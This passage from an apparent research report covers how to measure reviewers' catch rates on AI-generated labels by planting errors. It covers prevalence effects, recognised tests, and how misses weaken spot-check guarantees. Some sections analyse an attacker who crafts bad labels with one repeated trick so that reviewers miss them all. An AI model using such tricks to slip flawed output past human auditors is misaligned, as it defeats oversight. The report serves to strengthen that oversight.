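If the organisation knows the recognised share, r, it can correct the measured rate. Assume that reviewers reject every planted error they recognise and catch a share c of the rest. Then

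observed = r + (1 − r) × c,

and solving for c gives

c = (observed − r) / (1 − r).

In the opening example, the corrected catch rate is (0.76 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.70. The miss rate is simpler to correct. Reviewers miss only planted errors they don't recognise, so the corrected miss rate is the observed one divided by 1 − r.

The airport's 88% can illustrate the effect. If screeners had recognised the 14% of images that looked artificial in general, the corrected rate would be about 86%. If they had recognised the full 34% with an artefact or an unrealistic scenario, it would be about 82%. Both are illustrations, since nobody measured how many images the screeners recognised. The correction matters more when the observed rate is lower:

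| Recognised share (r) | Corrected rate if 88% observed | Corrected rate if 70% observed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87% | 68% |
| 14% | 86% | 65% |
| 34% | 82% | 55% |

When the catch rate falls from 88% to 82%, the miss rate rises from 12% to 18%, so 50% more errors get through.

For a given r, the formula gives the lowest possible catch rate on unrecognised items, because it assumes that reviewers catch every item they recognise. Reviewers may still accept the label on a recognised item, for instance when they know it is a test but can't see what is wrong with it. If they catch recognised items at least as often as unrecognised ones, the true catch rate on unrecognised items lies between the corrected rate and the observed rate.

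Recognition also reduces the amount of useful data. With 81 planted errors and a catch rate of 70%, the margin of error is about ±10 points. If reviewers recognise 27 of the 81 and catch all 27, only the other 54 show how they perform on ordinary work. The remaining 30 of the 57 catches would come from those 54, giving a catch rate of 56% with a margin of about ±13 points. Uncertainty about r widens the margin further.

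If the organisation knows which items reviewers recognised, it can drop those items and calculate c from the rest. It then doesn't have to assume that reviewers caught every item they recognised. In *Use of Simulated Patients to Evaluate Combined Oral Contraceptive Dispensing Practices*, researchers sent actors posing as customers to pharmacies. To exclude visits that pharmacists had detected, the researchers asked them to phone if they suspected a visit was a test.

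### Estimating the recognised share

After a test, an organisation can ask reviewers which items they think were planted. But reviewers may suspect an item was planted simply because its label is wrong. Suppose they catch 70 of 100 planted errors through ordinary review and later say that 30 of those 70 were probably tests. Excluding those 30 leaves 40 catches out of the remaining 70 errors, or 57%, even though the original 70% was correct.

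The list that reviewers see should therefore also contain native errors that experts have confirmed, preferably of the same types and with the same mix of caught and missed items. If reviewers pick out a share h of the planted errors and a share g of the native ones, a rough estimate is

r = (h − g) / (1 − g).

If reviewers pick 40% of the planted errors and 20% of the native ones, r is (0.40 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or 25%. This assumes that they are as likely to pick a native error as a planted error they did not recognise. Reviewers should also say when they became suspicious, because a suspicion that arose after a decision cannot have affected it.

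Reviewers should be asked whether they recognised planted items after the test, since asking during it encourages them to look for such items. But by then, reviewers who have checked thousands of labels may have forgotten what they thought of any particular one.

Another method is to show some planted errors to the same reviewers more than once and compare the catch rate at the first showing with the rate at later ones. A rise suggests that reviewers remember the items, but it could also mean that they have become better at the job or learned the right answers from feedback.

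Comparing fresh items with reused ones during the same weeks separates memory from general improvement. The organisation should make one pool of planted errors and choose at random which to use early and reuse later, and which to hold back. If reviewers catch 64% of the fresh items and 73% of the reused ones, the same assumption as before gives the share of reused items they remembered:

r = (0.73 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) = 25%.

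This method cannot detect clues that fresh and reused items share, such as an odd writing style, because reviewers could recognise both kinds equally often and the two catch rates would match. An organisation therefore also needs to ask reviewers whether they recognised planted items. It can have outsiders repeat the test with their own materials, as the TSA did, but their errors must be as difficult as the organisation's.

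No published study appears to have estimated r for people who review AI labels. The share of tests discovered in Houston is a poor substitute, because forensic analysts handle physical evidence and examine each case closely. Label reviewers may spend only seconds on an item, which gives them less time to notice clues, but they see far more items and so have more chances to learn a pattern. It is also unknown how quickly they begin to remember reused items, or whether they recognise planted preference labels more easily than planted categories. Planting both fresh and reused items in live work, then giving reviewers a questionnaire, would answer much of this.

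### Making tests harder to recognise

Using each planted error only once stops reviewers from remembering it or warning colleagues about it, but it takes a lot of expert time. If ten reviewers each see 30 planted errors, the organisation needs 300 items instead of 30. If three experts each spend five minutes on every item, the extra 270 items take about 68 hours of expert time.

The organisation can remove clues in the format by adding planted errors at the point where the AI labeler's output enters the system, so that the software gives them ordinary identifiers and dates. If the labeler explains its choices, the organisation can have it write the argument for the wrong answer too, so that the style matches. But this makes planted errors harder to find afterwards, and a mistake in the key that lists them could leave them in the training data.

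This kind of disguise takes staff and money. Houston spent about $16,000 on its first 400 tubes of blood and nearly $29,000 on blood samples in 2018. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like theirs needs at least two full-time employees. Planted labels need no physical supplies, but someone still has to study ordinary work and keep the planted items looking like it.

Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend projecting more threats into packed bags, where they look more realistic. They would still project some among loose items, because screeners might otherwise stop paying attention to those trays. Label tests involve the same compromise, since planting errors only where they are easy to disguise would leave other kinds of work untested. They also suggest combining bags and threats in advance and checking the images before use. At an airport, this works only if screeners can't see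 the real bag. Label reviewers usually see only what is on their screens, so checking each planted item in advance is practical in label tests.

Organisations can also restrict who knows about a test. The TSA's Inspection office, which runs a separate testing programme, does not tell an airport's security director about a test until just before it starts. It tests several checkpoints at once and leaves after the first round, because it has found no reliable way to stop the news from spreading. It also sets rules in advance that exclude results from officers already tested with the same item. A labelling organisation could have outsiders test all its teams in the same week. But a short test needs a higher planting rate to collect enough data, which makes the test easier to notice.

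The organisation can also plant correct gold items, made in the same way as the planted errors. If half of the test items have correct labels, a reviewer who recognises a test still has to work out whether the label is right. However, the reviewer may take more care than usual, so the measured catch rate could still be too high. The organisation also has to prepare twice as many test items.

Delaying feedback until the end of a test makes it harder for reviewers to learn what planted errors look like, although they lose prompt correction. An easy precaution is to give a trial batch to someone who knows the work but has not seen the answer key. If that person can tell which errors were planted, the organisation can ask what revealed them and fix it before the test begins.

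## Does planting errors change how reviewers work?

Planting errors can change the catch rate it is meant to measure, even if reviewers never recognise an error as planted. Planting makes wrong labels more common, and people find common things more easily than rare ones. Reviewers who know about the tests may work more carefully, and feedback on the results shows them what to look for. An organisation may welcome these effects, but a catch rate measured under them may overstate how often reviewers catch wrong labels in weeks without them.

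### Rare targets are easier to miss

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, varied how often a target appeared in an artificial baggage-screening task. When they cut the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed quadrupled, according to a summary in Chen and Howe's *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016). Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

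Some of these misses are accidental, because people who answer "no" hundreds of times start to do it automatically. Chen and Howe report that letting people correct their answers removed the effect in easy searches but not in difficult ones. An "undo" button might therefore help label reviewers catch obvious errors but not subtle ones.

Wolfe and colleagues (2013) found that professionals are also susceptible, in a study of newly trained airport screeners. A burst of images with many threats made the screeners more willing to report a threat, both during the burst and in the images that followed.

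Each kind of target seems to have its own prevalence effect. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of searches in a phone game where players look for illegal items in luggage. Players had a 92% success rate at finding items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% for items that appeared in less than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If 1% of an AI labeler's output is wrong and the errors are of ten equally common kinds, a reviewer sees each kind on average once in a thousand labels.

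### Known cancers in a working clinic

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect by planting cases in a hospital's breast-screening service. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with a visible cancer and 50 without one to the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists. The planted cases had invented names and numbers, and no radiologist reported recognising one. Adding them raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%.

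Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases, half of which had cancer, in a single session of about three hours.

| | Clinic (about 1% with cancer) | Laboratory (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

The difference in misses is statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms could be due to chance. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were visible to people looking for them.

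The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made the radiologists less careful there. The researchers could not separate the effect of prevalence from that of setting, because raising the cancer rate in the clinic even to 10% would have revealed the study, and reproducing a 1% rate in the laboratory would have required thousands of healthy cases.

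The laboratory session is like an announced test of label reviewers that contains many errors, and the clinic is like planting errors only occasionally. The miss rate was two and a half times as high in the clinic as in the laboratory.

This also casts doubt on some catch rates in earlier sections. In the experiments by Beck and colleagues and by Edakoth and colleagues, more than half of the scored items were wrong. People might catch a smaller share of errors in a spot-check where 1% of the labels are wrong. Medical studies of AI often add extra cases of disease too. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports 1,760 readings by radiologists who followed an AI first reader. The radiologists missed 45 cancers, 32 of which the AI had also missed. Cancer was more common in this cohort than in ordinary screening, so these figures may not show how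 often radiologists would overlook the AI's misses in everyday work.

### Do people see less or just reject less?

If errors are rare, reviewers may become worse at telling wrong labels from correct ones (a lower d′) or more reluctant to reject labels (a higher criterion). Most laboratory evidence points to reluctance. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which targets were present about half the time with searches in which they were present at most 30% of the time. When targets were rare, the criterion rose by 1.8 standard deviations (95% interval 1.5 to 2.1), while d′ differed by 0.13 standard deviations, which was not clearly distinguishable from zero. Smaller studies found larger shifts in the criterion, possibly because some weak results went unpublished, but the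 effect is too large for unpublished results to account for all of it.

The clinic results seem less clear-cut because the radiologists may have searched less well as well as become more reluctant to flag a case. False alarms fell from 27% to 20%, while misses rose from 12% to 30%. If the radiologists had only become more reluctant, that fall in false alarms would have come with a rise in misses to about 17%. This is weak evidence because there were only 50 cases of each type.

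If planting errors mostly makes reviewers more reluctant to accept labels, planting more of them will raise the false rejection rate along with the catch rate. Chen and Howe saw this when they tested planting as a way to reduce missed cancers. In their second experiment, students looked for blurry discs that stood in for tumours. Under one procedure, two people read every image and 4% of the images had a target. Under the other, one person read each image, and extra images with known targets raised the share to 44%. The students knew about the extra images and received feedback on them. They found more of the real targets, but their false alarm rate nearly tripled to about 20%, and their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) stayed about the same. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Catching more errors might still justify the extra false rejections in label review, where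 they don't lead to frightening calls to patients.

The effect may be weaker in label review, because reviewers rarely find out whether an ordinary decision was right. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in the criterion when people received feedback after each item. If targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there. In experiments they describe on matching faces and identifying diseased blood cells, people became more reluctant to report a target only when they received feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, people even broadened their idea of a category as it became rarer. Label reviewers often classify too, so their catch rate might fall only slightly when errors are rare, or not at all, and an organisation has to measure the change in its own reviewers.

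### Planting helps most with the errors that are planted

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered known targets through a search task, much as an organisation would plant errors. In one experiment, people looked for a T or an O among similar letters. Each target appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays, and the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that always had a target. When all the extra targets were Ts, people found more of the ordinary Ts but no more of the ordinary Os. The reverse happened when the extra targets were all Os.

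In another experiment, with 81 people, four-fifths of the extra displays contained one of the two target letters. People's detection rate for ordinary targets rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for that letter and from 66.9% to 69.9% for the other, though the second increase may be chance. Detection of the common letter improved even when people received no feedback, so Becker and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to a belief that this letter had become more common. Eye tracking in a separate experiment showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter they saw most often.

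A test that plants mostly one kind of error could therefore raise the catch rate it measures for that kind. Suppose an organisation plants wrong categories, but its AI labeler mostly leaves labels out. Reviewers may start to check categories more closely, which would raise the measured catch rate without helping them catch missing labels.

Letters are an extreme case, because a T and an O share no features. Seeing one kind of error often may help reviewers catch a rarer, related kind. Chen and Howe describe earlier baggage experiments in which people told to look for any tool found a rare tool more often if another tool appeared frequently. But a water bottle that appeared in 44% of the images did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%.

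### Effort depends on how many errors people expect

The prevalence effect concerns what people do while they search, but they also decide how long to search. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models this decision. If an error is present, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − exp(−V/κ),

where exp is the exponential function and κ is the average time it takes to find an error. With a κ of five minutes, a checker finds 63% of errors in five minutes and 86% in ten, so each extra minute brings less than the one before.

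The checker stops when another minute costs more than it is expected to save. Let p be the share of items the checker believes to be wrong, D the cost of a missed error in minutes of later work, and R the time it takes to repair an error once found. The best checking time is

V = κ × ln(p / p₀), where p₀ = κ / (D − R).

If p is below p₀, the best choice is not to check at all. Above it, putting this V into the first formula gives a catch rate of 1 − p₀/p. In Lijo's example, κ is 5, R is 10 and D is 600, so p₀ is 0.85%:

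| Errors the checker expects | Checking time | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | none | 0% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% |
| 4% | 7.8 minutes | 79% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% |

The catch rates depend only on the ratios between the times, so they would be the same for a label that takes seconds to check. Suppose 2% of labels are wrong and an organisation plants about the same number of errors. Reviewers who notice the change will expect errors in 4% of labels, and their catch rate will rise from 58% to 79%. The organisation will report 79%, but after the test its reviewers will gradually return to 58%.

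Real reviewers will not follow this table exactly. The model assumes that they weigh the harm from a missed error even though it usually falls on someone else, and it leaves out false rejections. The figures also depend on the exponential detection curve. Lijo proves more generally that, for any detection curve, a checker who expects fewer errors never does better by checking more.

Lijo tested the idea on an AI reviewer, a Claude model that checked short financial briefs written by another Claude model. Each brief contained nine figures from company filings, and the reviewer could look up the true values one at a time. Lijo told it to count each lookup as three minutes of work and each missed error as ten hours lost. Lijo planted a wrong figure in 12 of the 40 briefs (30%) and had the reviewer check all 40 twice, once after telling it the true error rate and once after telling it the rate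 was 3%.

When the reviewer had the true rate, it left no wrong figures in the briefs. When it had the false rate, it made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews, and a wrong figure remained in nine briefs (22.5%). Twelve briefs had contained an error, so the miss rate was 75%. The reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so it missed errors only when it hadn't looked up such a line. Adding an instruction to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped.

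The reviewer did not adjust its effort gradually, as the model predicts. In a related experiment where it was told the true error rate, it checked either everything or nothing in 96% of reviews, switching near the rate at which a full check became worthwhile. Lijo states that the experiment provides no direct evidence about people. A person also has to learn the error rate from experience, which is slower than reading it in an instruction.

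### Feedback and the sense of being watched

Crowdsourcing companies sometimes reveal a gold item after a worker answers it and show how accurate the answer was, a practice called visible gold. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues tested this at Amazon in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*. Online workers drew boxes around every face in a photograph, and their accuracy fell as the number of faces rose, up to 14. Of the five remedies the researchers tried, including bonuses, higher pay for crowded images and splitting up the task, only visible gold made the boxes more accurate.

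The best version tested workers at the start and regularly during the work, and gave warnings and bonuses based on the results. It raised accuracy by 7.5% compared with no visible gold, and by 5.7% compared with a basic version. The workers drew their own boxes rather than reviewing an AI's, so these gains don't measure a change in catch rate. They show that tests with feedback and consequences can improve the work being tested.

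Beck and colleagues found that three wrong suggestions at the start made no difference to later performance, which seems to suggest the opposite. But participants could learn from those suggestions only if they noticed the errors, and the later suggestions soon gave both groups reason to expect errors. Over the whole task, one group saw seven wrong suggestions out of ten and the other saw four, a much smaller contrast than 50% against 1%.

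Longer exposure did work in a baggage experiment that Chen and Howe describe. Wolfe and colleagues showed people 1,000 images, 2% of which had targets. Among these they inserted ten blocks of 40 images, half of which had targets, and gave feedback on all the images in these blocks. People then missed rare targets no more often than common ones, but they raised more false alarms. Such effects fade within a few dozen images. A few planted errors in the morning therefore probably won't change how a reviewer works all day, but regular tests with feedback could.

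Simply knowing that they are being watched may also change how reviewers work. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which filming people during a search improved their detection overall but did not reduce the prevalence effect. Announcing tests in advance could raise the catch rate on every kind of error, including kinds the organisation never plants.

### Short campaigns and permanent planting

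Suppose an organisation runs a short test campaign in which 20% of the items are planted errors. If 1% of its ordinary labels are wrong, about one in five of the labels reviewers see in the campaign will be wrong, compared with one in a hundred normally. Their catch rate during the campaign is weak evidence of how they work at the normal error rate.

If an organisation plants errors permanently, the measured catch rate continues to apply because reviewers keep working under the conditions in which it was measured. For example, if 2% of the items are always planted errors, reviewers always work with about 3% wrong labels. If the organisation stops planting after a good result, the measured rate no longer applies. Evans and colleagues suggest that clinics could make planted cases a routine part of quality checks.

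Airports already plant fake threats, called projected threats, as a permanent part of screening. Riz à Porta and colleagues write that the purposes of these threats include measuring performance, showing screeners targets more often and giving regular feedback. Becker and colleagues cite research in which screeners detected more threats at airports with the system than at airports without it, and found the work more engaging. But the detection figures may include tests that screeners recognised, and feedback makes tests easier to recognise. An organisation that wants to both improve reviewers' work and measure it could give feedback on one set of planted errors and measure the catch rate on a separate set without feedback.

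An organisation can sometimes adjust a campaign's results to estimate the catch rate in ordinary weeks. Correct gold items do not make errors more common, so it can keep using them in those weeks to measure the false rejection rate. Suppose reviewers catch 85% of planted errors during the campaign and falsely reject 6% of correct labels, which gives a d′ of about 2.6. In ordinary weeks they falsely reject 2%. If d′ has not changed, their ordinary catch rate is about 70%. If the 2% comes from ten rejections among 500 correct items, the uncertainty from chance alone is about 60% to 79%. The true rate is lower still if reviewers also search less carefully outside the campaign.

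### Varying the planting rate

An organisation can measure the size of the effect more directly by planting errors at different rates and comparing the results. The organisation assigns batches at random to, say, 1% and 8% planted errors, using the same mix of errors in both. Each reviewer should stay at one rate for several days, because expectations take time to form and carry over from one batch to the next.

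If reviewers catch the same share of planted errors at both planting rates, prevalence probably matters little for them. If they catch 65% at the low rate and 80% at the high rate, the 65% figure is closer to their performance in ordinary work. Detecting a gap of that size with 80% power takes about 135 planted errors at each rate, which means about 13,500 items at the 1% rate, and more if results cluster by reviewer.

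Random assignment should give both groups of batches about the same share of native errors. If the groups are equally large and experts confirm 79 native errors among the rejected labels in one and 58 in the other, reviewers in the first group caught about a third more. This comparison shows whether the extra vigilance extends to errors that nobody planted, and it doesn't require knowing how many native errors there were.

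Extrapolating to a planting rate of zero is risky, because the catch rate may fall fastest when errors are rarest. In Lijo's example with 2% native errors, planting another 2% gives a catch rate of 79% and planting another 4% gives 86%. A straight line through those two points predicts 72% without planting, but the model gives 58%. The lowest planting rate should therefore be as close to zero as the organisation can manage. Varying the rate also can't measure the effect of being watched, since reviewers know about the tests at every rate.

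### Fairness to the people being tested

An organisation can tell reviewers that it plants errors, what it does with the results and who sees them, without saying which items are tests. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study had given written consent, and they still did not recognise the planted cases. Chen and Howe told their participants about the extra images because they thought it would be impossible to deceive professional radiologists in a clinic. Reviewers are likely to find out about secret testing eventually, and those who feel tricked may start looking for tests.

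Reviewers also need a way to dispute a gold answer, since even unanimous experts can be wrong. They can only object if they see the items they supposedly missed, so the organisation eventually has to reveal those items and then stop using them. If an independent expert agrees with the reviewer, the organisation should remove the item from everyone's results, including the team's catch rate.

Riz à Porta and colleagues explain that at many airports, under EU rules, screeners whose detection rate on projected threats is too low must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Yet screeners at one airport judged about a third of the projected images to be flawed, so a screener's score may depend partly on which images they were shown.

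Luck affects scores even more when the number of items is small. Suppose reviewers see ten planted errors a month and must catch at least six. A reviewer whose true catch rate is 70% will fail in 15% of months, and has an 86% chance of failing at least once in a year. A reviewer whose true catch rate is only 50% will pass in 38% of months. Cutting pay or dismissing people based on these results would punish many good reviewers and miss many poor ones. It is better to retest a reviewer who scores low on a larger set of new items, and to provide training if the second score is also low.

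Penalties also change how reviewers work. A reviewer who loses pay for every missed error but nothing for a false rejection has a reason to reject whenever in doubt, so any score that affects pay should also count false rejections of correct gold items. If the organisation only needs the team's catch rate for its spot-check calculation, it can avoid most of these problems by pooling the results and not keeping individual scores.

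## How much should a measured miss rate lower a spot-check's promise?

Missed errors weaken a spot-check as a smaller sample would. If an organisation reviews 5% of its AI labels and its reviewers catch 70% of the wrong ones they see, the check is only as powerful as a 3.5% sample with perfect reviewers. How much this lowers the detection guarantee depends on how many labels are wrong and whether reviewers tend to miss the same ones.

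### Deriving the guarantee

Suppose an AI labeler has produced 20,000 labels, of which k = 60 are bad, and people review a random 5% (q = 0.05). Any particular bad label has a 95% chance of escaping review. The chance that all 60 escape is 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times, or 4.6%. With perfect reviewers, the detection guarantee is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^k = 1 − 0.95^60 = 95.4%.

If reviewers are imperfect, finding a bad label takes two steps. The label must enter the sample, which has probability q, and the reviewer must then reject it, which has probability c. The chance of both is qc, so the guarantee becomes

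1 − (1 − qc)^k.

With a catch rate of 0.7, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.965^60, or 88.2%. It falls to 60.8% with a catch rate of 0.31, the rate for figures that broke the task's rules in Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment. The chance of finding no errors is therefore 11.8% in the first case and 39.2% in the second, compared with 4.6% for perfect reviewers.

The loss is smaller when there are many bad labels, because reviewers then get more chances to catch one:

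| Bad labels (k) | Perfect reviewers | c = 0.7 | c = 0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64.2% | 51.0% | 26.8% |
| 60 | 95.4% | 88.2% | 60.8% |
| 150 | over 99.9% | 99.5% | 90.4% |

Both formulas require a random sample of all the AI labels. If people review only the labels that the AI labeler marks as uncertain, they never see its confident mistakes. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove a similar result for filters that pass some items on for review and exclude the rest. No number of labels on the items that passed can put a useful limit on how many relevant items the filter excluded.

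Reviewing the first 1,000 labels instead of a random 1,000 is also risky. Harris's *An Overview of the Quality Control Program* describes how the US National Center for Health Statistics checked clerks who turned medical records into codes. Errors in such work are generally not spread randomly through a batch, so a sample from the beginning can misrepresent the rest.

### Restoring the guarantee

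Only the product of q and c matters in the formula, so an organisation can make up for a low catch rate by raising the audit rate from q to q/c. For a catch rate of 0.7, the new audit rate is 0.05/0.7, or about 7.1%, which means reviewing about 1,430 labels instead of 1,000. For a catch rate of 0.31, it is about 16.1%, or 3,230 labels.

This is impossible if q/c exceeds 100%. An organisation that already reviews 40% of its labels with a catch rate of 0.31 would need to review 129% of them. Even if it reviewed every label, its check would be only as powerful as perfect reviewers checking a 31% sample.

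The organisation can also keep the audit rate and claim only to detect larger numbers of bad labels. With a catch rate of 0.7, a 5% audit has a 95.4% chance of detecting a problem if there are about 86 bad labels instead of 60. With a catch rate of 0.31, the same chance requires about 197 bad labels.

The loss grows if the organisation has to catch every contaminated batch. If ten batches each contain 60 bad labels, perfect reviewers have a 62% chance of finding at least one bad label in every batch. Reviewers who catch 70% of the bad labels they see have a 29% chance.

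### The same calculation in animal health and medical coding

Vets face this problem when they test a sample of animals to show that a herd or country is free of a disease. *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease* (Cameron and Baldock, 1998) reports that most earlier surveys had assumed a perfect test, an infinite population or both. It gives an exact formula for imperfect tests and finite populations, a simpler approximation and a computer program.

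Sergeant (2012), in *Important formulae for surveillance*, gives an approximation for the chance of detecting disease:

1 − (1 − Se × n/N)^d.

Here Se is the test's sensitivity (the share of diseased animals it detects), n/N is the share of animals tested, and d is the number of diseased animals. Replacing these with the catch rate, the audit rate, and the number of bad labels gives the formula for a spot-check.

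The US Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) also divides by sensitivity when it calculates sample sizes. In an example from APHIS's *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables*, a herd of 1,000 contains ten infected animals and the test detects 86% of infections. Finding at least one infected animal with 95% confidence takes a sample of 300. By the same formula, a perfect test would need about 260. Planning around a reviewer is harder because a reviewer's sensitivity, unlike a laboratory test's, can fall when errors are rare or the work becomes boring.

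Missed errors can do more damage if the rule for accepting a batch tolerates some errors. Such rules are common in acceptance sampling, in which an inspector checks a sample and then accepts or rejects the whole batch. In one plan that Harris describes, a checker examined 90 items and passed the batch if no more than seven were wrong. A batch with 14% errors would pass 5.3% of the time if the checker caught every error, but 70.6% of the time if the checker missed half, because the sample would contain about 13 errors and the checker would notice only about six. When no more than 4% of the items in the batch were wrong, the checker's misses made very little difference to how often it passed.

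It was realistic to assume that checkers missed half the errors. In some cases, checkers who could see the original clerk's code accepted as many as 70% of the wrong codes. At that miss rate, the batch with 14% errors would pass about 96% of the time. The center therefore had nearly all its coding checked by people who coded the same records without seeing the first clerk's codes.

### When the catch rate is uncertain

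If reviewers catch 21 of 30 planted errors, the 95% interval for their catch rate runs from about 51% to 85%. In the example with 60 bad labels, this puts the guarantee between about 79% and 93%. An organisation that wants a claim it can defend should promise the lower limit, 79%, rather than 88.2%.

Someone who wants a best estimate instead of a safe minimum can average the guarantee over the possible catch rates. This gives a lower figure than putting the average catch rate into the formula. If c is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5, the guarantee is either 93.7% or 78.1%, which averages 85.9%. Using the average catch rate of 0.7 would give 88.2%.

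The difference is an example of Jensen's inequality. The guarantee rises with the catch rate, but each further increase in the catch rate raises it by less. Raising c from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 5.5 points to the guarantee, while lowering c from 0.7 to 0.5 subtracts 10.1, so the possible gain doesn't offset the possible loss.

When reviewers differ in ability, dividing a spot-check among them can raise its guarantee. Suppose half of a team's reviewers each catch 90% of wrong labels and the other half each catch 50%. If one randomly chosen reviewer checks the whole sample, the guarantee is 85.9%. If software divides the same sample at random among the whole team, the guarantee rises to 88.2%, because the outcome no longer depends on one person.

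The averaging effect is small if the uncertainty comes only from the size of the test. If every catch rate seemed equally likely before the test, the average guarantee after 21 catches out of 30 is about 87%. The 79% guarantee is lower because it has to hold even if the reviewers were lucky in the test.

Neither figure accounts for planted errors that reviewers recognised as tests, so the organisation should correct the catch rate for those before using it here. If the organisation is worried about an attacker, it should use the catch rate for the kind of error an attacker would choose.

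### When the same trick fools reviewers every time

The formula with c assumes that each bad label gives the reviewer a new chance to catch the problem. That may be false if all 60 come from the same trick. For example, an attacker could mark the worse of two answers as better whenever the worse one cites an impressive but irrelevant study. A reviewer would then catch either all of these labels in the sample or none of them, depending on whether they check the citations.

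Suppose there is a 70% chance that the person doing the spot-check sees through the trick. The check succeeds only if that person sees through it and the sample also contains at least one of the bad labels. The guarantee is then

c × [1 − (1 − q)^k] = 0.7 × 95.4% = 67%.

With independent misses, the guarantee was 88.2%. Without that independence, a larger sample barely helps, because the guarantee could not rise above 70% even if the reviewer read all 20,000 labels. With a catch rate of 0.31, the limit would be 31%.

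Many cases will fall between these extremes. If the 60 bad labels come from three different tricks, 20 from each, and reviewers have an independent 70% chance of seeing through each trick, the guarantee is about 83%.

The guarantee falls only when missing one bad label makes a reviewer more likely to miss the others. Differences in difficulty do not lower it if they are independent from one label to the next. If reviewers have a 90% chance of catching each of 30 bad labels and a 50% chance of catching each of the other 30, the guarantee is still 88.2%. Sergeant's formula likewise uses the average sensitivity when sensitivity varies between animals.

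A catch rate of 70% could come from either kind of reviewer, so the average does not show which formula applies. To find out, an organisation can plant several errors based on the same trick in each test batch, using a different trick for each batch. Suppose it plants six errors in each of ten batches, and reviewers catch 42 of the 60. If they caught all six in seven batches and none in the other three, their misses are shared. If they caught about four in every batch, their misses are close to independent.

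### Does a second reviewer help?

If a second person also checks every label in the sample and misses errors independently of the first, at least one of them catches a wrong label with probability 1 − (1 − c)². For two people who each catch 70% of wrong labels, this is 91%, and the guarantee rises from 88.2% to 93.9%.

But reviewers often find the same errors hard. In the earlier example with 60 easy and 40 hard errors, each reviewer catches 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, or 62% overall. The formula for independent misses gives the pair a catch rate of 86%, but the true figure is 74%:

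0.6 × (1 − 0.1²) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.738.

The second reviewer therefore adds 12 points, about half of what the formula implies. If the second reviewer can see the first one's verdict, the gain may be even smaller.

The second reviewer would usually help more by checking different labels. Assume that each reviewer has a catch rate of 70% and that their misses are independent. If they check separate 5% samples, they cover 10% of the data and the guarantee is 98.7%. If they do the same amount of work but both check the same 5%, it is 93.9%.

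Giving the second reviewer new labels is better even if all the bad labels come from one trick, provided each person has a separate 70% chance of seeing through it. The guarantee is then 89% if the two review different labels and 87% if they review the same ones. One person reviewing the whole 10% alone would reach only 70%. Against this kind of attack, adding a different person helps far more than adding labels, but it does not help if everyone on the team falls for the trick.

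### One true alarm among many false ones

So far, a bad label has counted as found if a reviewer rejects it, but reviewers also reject some correct labels. The sample of 1,000 contains about three of the 60 bad labels, and reviewers with a 70% catch rate reject about two of those three. If they also wrongly reject 2% of correct labels, they reject about 20 correct labels in the same sample.

A batch with no bad labels would produce about 20 rejections as well. An organisation can't treat one rejection as evidence of a problem, because nearly every batch will have at least one. Counting the rejections doesn't help much either. An alarm set at 28 or more rejections would go off for about 5% of clean batches and only about 12% of batches with 60 bad labels.

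The guarantee of 88.2% therefore holds only if someone investigates every rejected label and recognises which ones are wrong. If the investigators confirm only 90% of the true errors, the effective catch rate is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%, and the guarantee falls to 85.3%. If a rejection counts only when a second reviewer independently agrees, and that reviewer also catches 70% of errors, the effective catch rate is 49% and the guarantee falls to 77.4%.

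Vets make the same trade-off. APHIS assumes no false positives when it calculates sample sizes, and recommends follow-up tests to make that nearly true. It warns that a procedure with almost no false positives will miss more real infections, so the calculation must use the sensitivity of the whole procedure, not just the first test. An organisation that plants errors should likewise count both how many the first reviewer rejects and how many the investigation confirms as errors.

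### What a clean audit proves

Suppose reviewers check 300 random labels and reject none. If a share e of all the labels were wrong, perfect reviewers would get this result with probability (1 − e)^300. That probability falls to 5% when e is about 1%, so a clean audit by perfect reviewers shows with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the labels are wrong. A common shortcut, the rule of three, estimates this limit by dividing three by the number of labels checked.

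When reviewers miss some errors, the audit limits only e × c, the share of labels that are wrong and that reviewers would reject, to about 1%. The limit on the error rate e is therefore about 1%/c, which is 1.4% for a catch rate c of 0.7 and 3.2% for a catch rate of 0.31. Among 20,000 labels, that means up to about 280 or 640 errors, compared with 200 if reviewers caught every error.

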